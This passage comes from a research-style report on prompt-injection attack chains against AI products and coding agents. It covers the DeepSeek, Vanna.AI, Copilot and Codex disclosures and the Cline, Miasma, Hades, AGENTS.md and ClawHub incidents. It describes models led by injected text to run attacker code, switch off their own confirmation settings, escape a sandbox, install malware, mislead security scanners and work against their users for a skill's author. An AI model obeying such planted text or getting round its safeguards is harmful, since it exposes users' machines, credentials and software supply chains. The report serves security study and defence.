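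These rates cover injections in general, and a worm must also get the model to copy it, so it would probably need to reach more recipients than estimated here. Few people send an assistant's email to 27 new recipients who all use a vulnerable assistant, but a mailing list or a popular code repository could reach that many in a morning.

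## Attack chains demonstrated against real products

The laboratory attacks on databases and agents mostly ran against test applications or simulated tools, but security researchers also attack products that people already use. A researcher typically builds a working chain against their own account or computer, reports it privately to the developer, and publishes the details once the developer has fixed the flaw. This shows that the product was vulnerable, at least in the configuration the researcher tried, but not that anyone else ever attacked it.

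Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a way out of the sandbox around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Zero Day Initiative told OpenAI of the flaw about two months before publishing on 28 April. The "0Day" label means that it disclosed the flaw before a fix was available.

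### DeepSeek and the script in the answer

In late 2024, Johann Rehberger discovered that DeepSeek's chat page would run code written by its model. According to *DeepSeek AI* on Embrace The Red, he asked the chatbot for a list of strings used to test for cross-site scripting. The page treated one of the strings in the reply as its own code, and his browser ran it.

So far he had only attacked himself. To attack another user, he needed to get text into that person's chat, and a document could carry it because DeepSeek let users upload files for analysis. He put an encoded script in a text file, along with an instruction to decode it and output only the result. The model followed the instruction and the page ran the script, which displayed his login token, the string the site used to identify him. Anyone with that token could take over his session.

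A third party could therefore supply the attack, but the victim had to upload the file. People often ask chatbots about documents others sent them, so this is easier to arrange than persuading someone to paste a strange prompt. Rehberger left out the final step of sending the token to another server. He calls it an easy addition, which is plausible for a script already running in the page.

The injection made the model write the script, and the page displayed the model's answer without sanitising it, which was the classical flaw. Rehberger encoded the script because recognisable scripts usually trigger web application firewalls and often make models refuse. This fits McHugh and colleagues' argument about firewalls, but Rehberger didn't compare encoded and plain versions on DeepSeek.

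He couldn't find a channel for security reports and used the app's contact form instead. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* shows how much a flaw's danger can depend on the delivery route. The security firm got a bank's chatbot to produce a script that could send requests to the bank as the logged-in customer. At first, the customer had to paste in the hostile prompt, which the firm thought would take heavy social engineering. The firm then moved the prompt into a payment reference, the short note attached to a transfer. The test fetched only the customer's email address, but only multi-factor authentication still stood in the way of emptying the account. The bank had no Content Security Policy to block any of the steps.

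### Vanna.AI and the chart code

Vanna.AI is an open-source library that lets people question a database in ordinary language. A model writes an SQL query, the library runs it, and the model then writes Python code to chart the result, which the library also runs. *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes how the software security company JFrog looked for SQL injection in Vanna.AI and found that the chart code was the bigger problem.

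The prompt for the chart code contained both the user's question and the SQL query, so an attacker could try to place instructions in either. The researchers first told the model to forget its instructions and laugh. The model did so, but the attack failed because the database rejected the output as an invalid query. They then asked for a valid query that only returned a fixed piece of text, and they wrote their instruction as that text. The database accepted the query, and the library copied the query into the prompt for the chart code. The model followed the instruction and put the researchers' code at the top of the chart program. In the demonstration, this code listed the files in the current folder.

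The query only carried the instruction from one prompt to the next and did not harm the database. The classical flaw was code injection, in which a program runs text that an outsider has influenced. Running the chart code in a sandbox would have contained the attack even if the model had followed the instruction, so the chain passes the two-question test.

Anyone who could ask Vanna a question could trigger the attack. In a private notebook, that person already controls the computer and gains nothing. But developers could also put Vanna behind a website or a Slack bot, where a stranger or a colleague might run code on someone else's server. The attacker is then a user of the model, but the injection still overrides the developer's instruction to write chart code. The charting feature was on by default. JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 out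 of 10 and lists every version as affected.

The library's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening installations. Each developer using Vanna therefore had to secure their own installation, whereas at DeepSeek one fix protected every visitor to the site. JFrog recommends sandboxes and checks on the model's output, and warns developers not to rely on standing instructions as a defence. In November 2024, OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5565* listed the exploitation status as "poc", meaning there was a public demonstration but no known attacks.

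JFrog calls this an "integrated" prompt injection because the application acts on the model's output. It calls injections that can only produce bad text "isolated". The distinction is useful for judging the likely damage, but it doesn't identify hybrid attacks. The email that gets the shop's assistant to forward recent invoices would also be integrated, though it uses no classical exploit.

### GitHub Copilot and its own settings

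In 2025, the agent mode of GitHub Copilot could create and change files in a developer's project without asking, and it saved the changes straight to disk. One of these files held the project's settings for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, including an experimental option to approve all of Copilot's actions automatically.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Rehberger used prompt injection to achieve remote code execution. The injected text told Copilot to turn off confirmations by adding an option to the settings file. The change took effect immediately, and the text then told Copilot to run a command. Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. In another test, he got Copilot to download malware and connect the computer to a command-and-control server.

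The injection supplied the two requests. The classical flaw was weak access control, which let a program that needed permission to run commands grant itself that permission. The first request, to edit a settings file, may not look dangerous to the model because coding assistants edit such files routinely.

The attacker could be anyone who could put text where a developer's Copilot would read it, such as a source file, a web page, a bug report or a reply from another tool. The developer had to set Copilot to work on that material, so MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists the flaw as requiring user interaction. Rehberger also hid the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times, but he found it unreliable because models often refuse such text and VS Code usually warns about the characters.

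He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft later told him that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in August. An assessment in MITRE's record, dated 13 August, gives the exploitation status as "none". The assessment was made very soon after the fix, so it does not cover any later attacks on developers who were slow to update.

Fixing one setting doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Rehberger told Microsoft that Copilot could also change other files, including one that defines automated tasks, and that malicious tool servers could be added. When developers use several agents in one project, one agent may also be able to rewrite another's permissions. Rehberger's preferred remedy was to have a person approve each file change before it takes effect. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page on a vulnerability tracker, reproduces a social media post of 27 November 2025 whose author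 reports having bypassed the August fix and says that Microsoft had released another fix, under CVE-2025-64660. The post gives no details, but Rehberger's list had already made a second route seem likely.

The Stack reports that GitHub's Michael Stepankin tested attacks that reached Copilot Chat through outside data. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model, but Stepankin could still trick it reliably, and he concluded that people must continue to monitor what the model does. An assistant that can switch off its own confirmations removes the safeguard GitHub relied on when the model failed. AgentHopper, Rehberger's demonstration worm, depended on flaws of this kind.

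### From a bug report to the Codex package

The longest attack chain began with a bug report and targeted everyone who installs Codex. Developers download the official Codex package millions of times a month from npm, a public library of JavaScript software. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026), published on 11 November 2026, describes how an attacker could have gained control of the package's contents. The two researchers, Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse, work for Depi, which sells a platform for finding such attack paths. The platform had flagged this one, but Depi's customers had thought the warning was a false positive. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab, explains the attack's steps and their limits.

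#### The labelling agent

OpenAI keeps the code for Codex on GitHub, where anyone can file a bug report, or "issue". An automated job in the build pipeline passed each new issue to a Codex agent, which chose labels for it such as "bug" or "documentation". A copy of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the file that defines this job, shows that it pasted the issue's title and text directly into the agent's prompt and let any GitHub user start it. According to *Codex GitHub Action*, OpenAI's documentation for the component, only people with write access to a project can start such a job by default. OpenAI had therefore loosened its own default, presumably because most bug reports on a public project come from strangers.

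The file gave the job read-only access to the repository and required the agent to answer in a fixed format. A separate job with permission to edit issues applied the labels. These precautions limited the damage from a misleading answer, but they did little to restrict what the agent could do before answering, including running commands.

#### Out of the sandbox

An attacker only had to open an issue containing hostile text. In Depi's tests, such text got Codex to run a script that the researchers had compressed and encoded to disguise it. At this point the attacker's code was running inside a Linux sandbox, which restricted its access to the network, files and other programs.

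The script escaped the sandbox through a debugging channel. The software that runs GitHub's automated jobs uses CoreCLR, a Microsoft runtime that places such channels in the computer's temporary folder so that programmers can inspect a running program. The sandbox blocked ordinary network connections but not these channels, so the script could use them to read the memory of the software running the job.

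That memory contained secrets. StepSecurity's *Triaging Runner.Worker Memory Read*, documentation from a company that sells monitoring for build pipelines, explains that GitHub decrypts a job's secrets into a single controlling process, so any program that can read its memory can take them. The secrets Depi was after were not in the agent's own environment. OpenAI had anticipated theft from memory, which is partly why its component removes the agent's administrator rights by default before the agent starts. The debugging channel was another way to access the same memory.

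#### Towards a release

Depi extracted two tokens. One gives access to the repository, limited to the job's permissions. The other lets a job use GitHub's supporting services, including the cache, which stores files that later jobs reuse.

The labelling job had read-only access to the repository, but it could still write to the cache. Until June 2026, GitHub gave every job a token that could do so, whatever event had started it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). An attacker could therefore leave a malicious file in the cache, and a more privileged job that tested Codex's code would restore and run it.

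In the last part of the plan, the attacker would create a fake Codex release, which a maintainer would presumably notice and delete. The deletion would start a job that the attacker had prepared, and the job could then obtain a short-lived identity token. Under npm's Trusted Publishing system, a valid token from an approved pipeline is enough to publish a package. The system spares developers from storing a permanent password that could be stolen, but it offers no protection once an attacker controls the pipeline. adnanthekhan's *Clinejection* describes a similar route through the coding tool Cline.

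The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the late ones.

| Step | What the attacker relied on | What Depi showed |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the labelling agent | Strangers' text in the prompt | Commands ran in Depi's test environment |
| Leave the sandbox | A reachable debugging channel | Worked under a looser sandbox setting than OpenAI's public one |
| Steal tokens | Secrets in the controlling process's memory | Extracted in the test environment |
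| Poison the cache | A token that can write to the cache | Depends on the permissions of the particular job |
| Publish an infected package | A fake release, its deletion and npm's trust in the pipeline | No malicious release confirmed |

Worty and Madder write that the vulnerability gave them control over the real package's publishing pipeline. Antipov's account supports a narrower claim, that Depi demonstrated the hardest technical steps in a copy and worked out how the rest would follow.

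The sandbox escape might not have worked in OpenAI's public configuration. Antipov reports that this configuration allowed the agent only to read files, whereas Depi tested the escape in a mode that also let it write to its working folder. Using a debugging channel involves sending data into it, which the read-only mode might have blocked. The copy of the labelling file, from spring 2026, doesn't specify a sandbox mode, so the read-only setting may have come from a default or from a later version. OpenAI warns users in its documentation not to rely on a read-only safety setting alone to protect secrets, but that warning isn't evidence that this escape would have worked.

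It is also unclear whether Martin and de la Brosse tested the cache step before or after GitHub changed its cache rules on 26 June 2026. They had worked together for six months by November, so either is possible. Since the change, GitHub has issued a read-only cache token when an outsider can trigger the event and the job runs in the context of the project's main branch. A stranger's bug report seems to meet both conditions, so an attacker who tried the same step today would probably need a different way to write to the cache.

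#### OpenAI's response

Depi reported the chain through Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for security researchers. Antipov reports that OpenAI replaced the labelling agent with a plain request to a model that has no tools for running commands. A hostile bug report might still mislead the new labeller, but it would probably only cause a wrong label.

This repair limits what a successful injection can do, which is one of two measures that the cloud security company Wiz recommends to developers in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*. The other is to control who can supply an agent's input, but closing the labeller to strangers would have defeated its purpose.

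Nobody has reported an attacker using this chain or confirmed that the official package was infected. Codex users didn't need to install a fix, because the flaw was in OpenAI's pipeline rather than in the program they had downloaded. OpenAI initially paid a $1,000 reward, but the final amount was still under review in mid-November, so the payment is weak evidence of how the company judged the later steps.

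OpenAI's account comes mainly through Depi, which thanks the company for allowing publication, and through Antipov's description of the repair. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) gives the company's own findings on an unrelated, real attack that reached it in May.

### From chat pages to build pipelines

Between 2024 and 2026, the targets in these four cases moved closer to where developers write and publish software, and the classical part of the attack chain grew longer.

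| Product | Classical weaknesses in the chain | What an attacker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024 | The page ran scripts in the model's answers | The account of a user who uploaded a hostile file |
| Vanna.AI, 2024 | The library ran model-written code without isolation | The machine running the library |
| GitHub Copilot, 2025 | The assistant could change its own security settings | A developer's computer |
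| OpenAI Codex, 2026 | The sandbox exposed a debugging channel, jobs shared a cache, and npm trusted the pipeline | A package with millions of monthly downloads |

The 2023 experiments on Bing Chat and a database chatbot fit the same pattern. By August 2025, Rehberger was publishing a report a day on flaws in AI products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ten targets from the first half of that month, eight of them coding agents. *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, July 2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN programme in which a repository that looked clean could let an attacker remotely control a Claude Code user's machine and steal credentials.

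Coding agents are attractive targets because they read material from strangers, can run commands, and often work in environments that hold the keys developers use to publish software. An attacker who hijacks a release reaches everyone who updates, rather than the one person usually affected by a hijacked chat session.

Depi needed more steps partly because OpenAI had more defences in place, which is a less alarming explanation than growing skill among attackers. Vanna ran the model's code without any isolation, so one flaw was enough. OpenAI had put its labelling agent in a sandbox, kept the important tokens out of the agent's environment and limited the job's access to the repository. Each added step is also another point where the chain can be broken. GitHub changed its cache rules for all projects, and the change may have disabled part of the Codex chain months before the chain became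 public.

Chat pages and web applications are still vulnerable. In June 2026, the security company Quarkslab described how its testers combined several model and web flaws to move from a low-privileged account to an administrator's. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a chain against Claude's browser extension that starts with an instruction hidden in an email and ends with the takeover of accounts on several platforms. This chain resembles the DeepSeek cross-site scripting attack, except that the agent can operate the browser itself.

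### Which chains become public

Researchers rarely write about assistants they failed to break, so a reader who sees ten successful chains can't tell how many products the researchers tried or how many attempts each success took. The demonstrations show that particular products were vulnerable, but readers can't use them to estimate what share of products are.

The apparent shift towards coding agents also partly reflects what a few people chose to test. Rehberger found two of the four main cases and wrote the daily reports of August 2025. If he had spent that month on banking chatbots, the trend would look different. Well-known products also attract more attention, because a flaw in Codex is more newsworthy than the same flaw in an obscure labelling tool.

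Commercial interests also influence which attack chains companies publish. JFrog ends its account of Vanna with a demonstration of its own scanner finding this kind of flaw, and Worty and Madder begin theirs with a warning from Depi's platform. Neither company had much reason to write up a chain that its product would have missed. There is little reason to doubt the flaws themselves, since Microsoft and OpenAI changed their products after receiving the reports and Vanna's maintainer published new advice. Commercial interest has more effect on how a company describes the steps it didn't carry out. In the Codex chain, those were the steps between stealing a token and poisoning a package.

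Developers also influence which chains are published, because researchers usually wait for a fix. The published chains are therefore mostly ones that no longer work, while unfixed flaws stay private. Counting CVE numbers doesn't correct for this. Vanna's flaw has two because the researcher Tong Liu found it independently and reported it through another programme, while Depi's chain against Codex has none.

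Besides Rehberger, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft, and Ari Marzuk appears to have found it at about the same time. These independent discoveries provide some evidence beyond any one company's account. If several researchers can find a flaw independently, an attacker could probably have found it too.

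## Attacks carried out by real attackers

In January 2026, somebody attacked Cline, an open-source coding agent, using an attack chain that a researcher had not yet published. About three weeks later, an unauthorised version of Cline reached developers through npm. This is the best-documented hybrid attack outside a laboratory, because the researcher, the company and several outside investigators all published accounts of it. Later that year, criminals spread malware through the settings, instruction files and add-ons of other agents, but much of that malware did not need a language model to follow any instruction.

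### How an issue title got code into Cline's pipeline

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to their GitHub project that had Claude, Anthropic's model, investigate and reply to every new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. The job let Claude run commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

Security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) noticed the weakness before the end of the month. The job pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote titles that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's project but led to Khan's altered version. Installing an npm package can automatically run a set-up script, so Claude had no chance to inspect the script first. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude installed the package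 every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

This first step gave an attacker very little. The job could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it could directly access was the key to Cline's paid Claude account. The publishing tokens belonged to a different job, which ran at night.

### Cache poisoning

Build pipelines keep a cache so that jobs don't have to download the same code libraries every time. A job saves a folder of libraries under a key, which is a label calculated partly from the project's list of libraries. A later job that calculates the same key loads the saved folder. In cache poisoning, an attacker saves a malicious folder under a key that a more privileged job will use. When that job loads the folder, it runs the attacker's code with the job's permissions.

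Cline's issue job and its nightly publishing job shared a cache because both ran on the project's main branch. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the issue job lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub gives each project 10 GB of cache unless the project pays for more, and it removes the least recently used entries when the total exceeds the limit. An attacker could save more than 10 GB of junk, wait for GitHub to remove the genuine entries, and then save poisoned ones under the same keys.

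Until 20 November 2025, GitHub cleared the excess only once every 24 hours. It then began clearing it as soon as the limit was exceeded. Khan says this change let attackers clear and poison a cache within minutes, during a single run of one job. The change made prompt injection against agents like Cline's much more dangerous.

The nightly job published a test version of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC. Cline's regular releases came from another job that didn't use the cache, but this didn't protect them, because the nightly job's tokens could publish them too. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product. On npm, Cline used the same package for the test and regular versions of its command-line program.

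The chain passes the two-question test. If Claude had ignored the title, the attacker could not have run code in the pipeline through this route. If the nightly job had downloaded its libraries afresh, the attacker would have obtained a Claude key but no way to publish anything. The chain against OpenAI's Codex package was similar, but nobody is known to have used it to publish a release.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

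Khan told Cline about the weakness on 1 January, and the company fixed it 39 days later.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness privately through GitHub and by email |
| 2 January | Khan tests hostile titles in a copy of the project that anyone can view |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan sends further messages and gets no answer |
| 28 January | A stranger opens an issue on Cline's real project with a hostile title, then closes it about five minutes later |
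| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly publishing jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the issue job within about 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan by email that they hold working tokens for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
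| 17 February, 11:26 | Somebody publishes Cline 2.3.0 with the old npm token |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 | Cline publishes a clean version and withdraws its recommendation of 2.3.0, then revokes the right token |

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how the exposed npm token stayed active. On 9 February, the company deleted the wrong token. It then checked an npm page that listed no active tokens, but the page omitted the exposed token, which still worked. Khan had passed on the anonymous email as a warning. Cline later told him that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully. The company now tests old tokens directly to confirm that they no longer work.

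Neither the ignored report nor the wrong deletion involved language models. Prompt injection and cache poisoning exposed the token, but the release would have failed if Cline had deleted that token eight days earlier.

StepSecurity flagged Cline version 2.3.0 after 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) describes two of the warning signs. A user account published this version by hand, whereas earlier releases had come from Cline's approved pipeline through npm's Trusted Publishing system. It also lacked the usual cryptographic record linking a package to its source code. Trusted Publishing didn't protect Cline because npm still accepted the older kind of token. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

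### How strong is the evidence for the injection?

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reconstructs the theft using an AI investigation tool. The hostile issue had disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue's title followed the wording of Khan's tests. Khan confirmed that his test copy had been public until recently, and Bargury thinks the attacker found it by watching Khan's activity. Bargury concludes with high confidence that whoever opened the issue stole Cline's publishing tokens and later released version 2.3.0.

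Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The nightly jobs that failed from 31 January had a fault in a clean-up step, which Khan recognised as a sign of his own published tool for demonstrating cache poisoning. The cache entry the jobs loaded also seemed to lack the libraries it should have contained. The sender of the anonymous email was also right that the npm token still worked when Cline believed it did not.

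The link between the issue and the failed jobs is less certain. The jobs failed three days after the issue appeared, although a nightly job should have loaded a poisoned cache within a day. The same account kept opening and closing issues until 31 January, so a later attempt may have been the one that worked. The first issue contained instructions for Claude to install a script, but Bargury couldn't recover that script, and the published accounts contain no log of a token leaving the pipeline.

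Other writers are more cautious than Bargury. Khan calls the issue job "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the thief took the token. Cline explains what an attacker could have done through the issue job, but confirms only that the token was exposed and that a third party used it.

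The method of the theft is more certain than the thief's identity. Khan's tool was public, and the security firm Aikido had already described the same mistake in other pipelines, so a second intruder could have poisoned the cache. But that person would also have needed a way to run code in Cline's pipeline, and anybody with a GitHub account could do that through the issue job. The theft was therefore probably a hybrid attack, whoever carried it out.

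The account that opened the issue had targeted another company, New Relic, in the preceding days. The attacker hid a command in the name of a code branch, and an automated job ran the command. This was a classical command injection with no language model involved. New Relic had set up that project for outsiders to test, and Bargury thinks the account's owner is a bug hunter rather than a criminal. That would explain the mild payload, but Cline had not given anyone permission to publish software to its users.

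### What version 2.3.0 did to its users

The unauthorised release contained Cline's program unchanged, but the attacker had added one line to the package's settings that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, describes the same change. Cline says that no malicious code reached users and that its editor extensions were unaffected.

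Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without asking the user, because it can run commands and read the whole disk, and its background service may keep running after the user removes Cline. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions that let an attacker take control of the service. This flaw matters little here, because the release installed the newest version of OpenClaw and, judging by the version numbers, the fix was already almost three weeks old. Likhith describes no case of anyone using an unwanted copy of OpenClaw to attack the user.

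SafeDep thinks the attacker wanted to prove that the attack was possible. The same line could have put a password stealer on every computer that installed the update, which is why Bargury objects to Cline's low severity rating. Cline was describing the harm to users, which was small, while Bargury was judging what the attacker could have done.

StepSecurity estimated that people and programs downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it, and accounts of the case often repeat this number. It doesn't measure how many machines were affected, because a build pipeline may download the same package many times a day onto temporary machines, and security scanners download new packages to inspect them. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) quotes Microsoft's threat researchers reporting a "small but noticeable uptick" in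 OpenClaw installations that day. This shows that the release reached real computers, but nobody has published a count of them.

### Miasma and the commands that start by themselves

On 3 June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through npm and GitHub at the same time. On npm, it ran when a developer installed one of 57 malicious packages. On GitHub, the attacker used stolen access tokens to add the worm to existing projects, and it ran when a developer downloaded and opened one of them. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) analyses the GitHub attack. SafeDep sells tools that block malicious packages, but it publishes the altered files, so other researchers can check its description.

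In a typical project, the attacker changed six files. One contained the worm, and each of the others made a different tool start it.

| Tool | What starts the worm | Does a model have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | A command in the project's settings, which runs when a session begins | No |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | The same kind of command | No |
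| VS Code | A task that runs when the developer opens the folder | No |
| npm | A replacement for the project's test command | No |
| Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent | A written rule telling the agent to run the file as part of setting up the project | Yes |

The first four triggers fail the two-question test because they work even if the model resists every prompt injection. Claude Code itself runs the command when a session begins, before the developer has asked the model for anything. Miasma was therefore mostly a classical attack on people who use agents.

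The Cursor rule is a prompt injection. It works only if the agent accepts the explanation about setting up the project, and it gains the attacker nothing without the malware that the agent then starts. A Cursor user whose machine was infected this way was therefore the victim of a hybrid attack. But the injection may have been unnecessary even in Cursor. Cursor is based on VS Code, and SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) lists it among the tools whose settings can contain commands, so the VS Code task might have started the worm first.

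Once running, the worm collected passwords and keys for cloud services, npm and GitHub, and saved them in public GitHub projects under accounts the attacker controlled. It then used the victim's GitHub token to add itself to other projects. The developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu lost control of five projects in 49 seconds, which SafeDep takes as a sign of automation. GitHub suspended Florescu's account during the incident, so his wife had to publish the warning for him.

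SafeDep searched GitHub for the altered settings files and found them in 123 projects. The true number was probably higher, because the search covers only some branches and files. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the worm reached 73 Microsoft projects. That number may be too high. The CyberSec Guru's *Miasma Worm Weaponizes AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes GitHub taking projects offline within 105 seconds, and a sweep that fast could include projects the worm had never altered. SafeDep doesn't know how the attacker first got in.

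Accounts also differ on how much warning a developer would get. Fogel, writing for Pillar Security, a company that sells monitoring for coding agents, says that several of the triggers run without asking for confirmation. SafeDep says that most tools ask once whether to trust a folder, and that developers click through without reading. The two accounts are partly compatible, because once a developer has trusted a folder, the tool doesn't ask again before running the command. VS Code blocks automatic tasks in folders the user hasn't trusted. But in this attack the hostile files arrived in projects that developers knew, often from a colleague's account, so asking whether they trust the authors doesn't help much. Build pipelines often disable these questions.

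### Hades and the text written for scanners

A successor to Miasma, which StepSecurity named Hades, appeared within days. It looked for the settings and instruction files of 14 AI tools and added either a command or a written instruction, depending on the tool. According to Fogel, Hades planted commands that run directly for Claude Code and VS Code, and text meant to steer the model for Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Aider. A security team needs different controls for each group, such as blocking automatic commands for the first and filtering hostile prompts for the second, because neither control stops the other kind of attack.

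Hades also contained prompt injections aimed at the language models that many security teams now use to examine suspicious files. StepSecurity found a comment at the top of the malware that was meant to persuade the model to declare the file clean. The security company Socket found another comment containing material that a safety-trained model would refuse to discuss, so that the model might stop before it reached the malicious code. Fogel gives no figures for how often either trick worked.

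Neither comment makes Hades a hybrid attack under the two-question test, because the malware would still run on any computer without such a scanner. The comments only make it harder to notice. Hades would be a hybrid attack against a company whose only check on new code was a language model that would otherwise have blocked the file, because the attack would then depend on the injection. Fogel advises using the model's verdict alongside checks that a comment can't influence, such as running the file in an isolated environment and observing what it does.

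The Hades malware installs a program that checks whether the stolen GitHub token still works and deletes the user's files if it doesn't. Victims who revoke the token too soon may therefore lose their work, whereas Cline put its users at risk by failing to revoke a token. Fogel recommends disconnecting the computer, removing the malware's background programs and only then revoking the token.

Fogel also examined a Hades file for which GitHub listed "claude" as the author. The name is no evidence of who or what wrote the file, because anyone can put any name in that field and nobody had signed the change cryptographically. Some readers nevertheless took it as proof that an AI agent had written the malware.

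### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md when they start and treat its contents as instructions. Developers use the file to tell the agent how a project works. In October 2026, an agent on a company computer read an AGENTS.md file that nobody at the company remembered creating, then tried to install an npm package known to be malicious.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October, is the original report of an attack that used an AGENTS.md file to try to make an agent install a malicious package. The file was in the Downloads folder, where the user had started the agent. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), an article by VPNLab.io's editors, describes the file as 13 KB of ordinary-looking engineering advice. Near the end, the file presented the package as a tool that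 the agent should install before starting the user's task. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and its product blocked the installation before any code ran.

Forever couldn't find out how the planted file that nearly infected a customer had arrived. A hostile website is one plausible source, because Forever's researchers showed that a web page can save a file with any name and contents to the Downloads folder without a click. Another is an archive that the user had downloaded and unpacked. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), a security engineer's review of the case, rightly separates the discovery of the file from Forever's later tests, since no evidence shows that a website planted the file.

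In the tests, Forever ran the attacker's own file with Codex on an isolated virtual machine. VPNLab.io's editors report that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Forever also tested Claude Code with similar files, and the headline of *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) gives a rate of about half. Claude Code used to read only its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder contains no CLAUDE.md, so the same planted file can now reach users of both products.

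Forever also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions there. Cornelißen points out that the report is also advertising and that nobody outside the company has checked the numbers. Businesses that pay to have their agents monitored probably use agents more than most, so the share among all companies may be lower.

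This attack was an attempted hybrid because it required the agent to follow the text, and the text would have achieved nothing without the malicious package. The injection succeeded on a real person's computer, but Forever stopped the classical part of the attack. In the Cline case, by contrast, the theft of the token is certain and the injection has to be inferred.

OpenAI and Anthropic do have something to patch, although Forever argues that an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as its developers intended. Forever reports that the planted file got the agent to rewrite its own configuration before installing the malware. Microsoft treated a similar ability in GitHub Copilot as a flaw and fixed it. An agent could also ignore instruction files in folders that browsers write to, or ask the user before following a new one. David advises users to avoid starting an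 agent in Downloads and to treat an instruction file as carefully as a program.

### Skills that ask for one more installation

OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker installed, has a marketplace called ClawHub where anyone can publish "skills", which are add-ons that consist mainly of written instructions for a task. OpenClaw follows these instructions with its normal access to the computer. Criminals began abusing the marketplace within weeks of its launch.

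Unit 42 (2026), the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, summarises the early findings. In February 2026, Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills in a campaign it called ClawHavoc, and Trend Micro confirmed that some delivered a program that steals passwords from Apple computers. ClawHub responded by scanning new skills for malware.

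Unit 42 then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for the financial charting service TradingView. Each listed a piece of software as a requirement and referred the agent to a page with a command to run. The command installed a password stealer. A third skill delivered the same kind of stealer as the first campaign. Its author had added 22 MB of meaningless characters to a text file because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

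Whether these skills are hybrid attacks depends on who runs the command. If OpenClaw runs it following the skill's instructions, the attack needs both the injected instruction and the malware. If the agent only relays the request and a person copies the command into a terminal, the attack is ordinary social engineering. Unit 42 mostly describes the instructions as directed at the agent, but the page behind the TradingView skills had instructions for the reader to open a terminal and paste in text. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc* says that the earlier campaign tricked users into running the code. None of these accounts gives the number of infections that happened each way, so the 341 skills can't all be counted as hybrid attacks.

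The last two skills used no malware. One gave financial advice and told the agent always to recommend products through links that earned the skill's author a commission. The author could change the list of products at any time without editing the skill. The other got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in its author's wallet, so that the author could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else. Both were prompt injection alone, because they worked by giving a model instructions that served the skill's author instead of the user. A malware scanner would find little in either because the harmful part is ordinary prose.

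TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, covers research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that steals passwords. One family of these copies had reached 1.7 million downloads. As with Cline, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. Some people may have downloaded a copy before the password-stealing code was added.

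### The compromised MemTensor plugin

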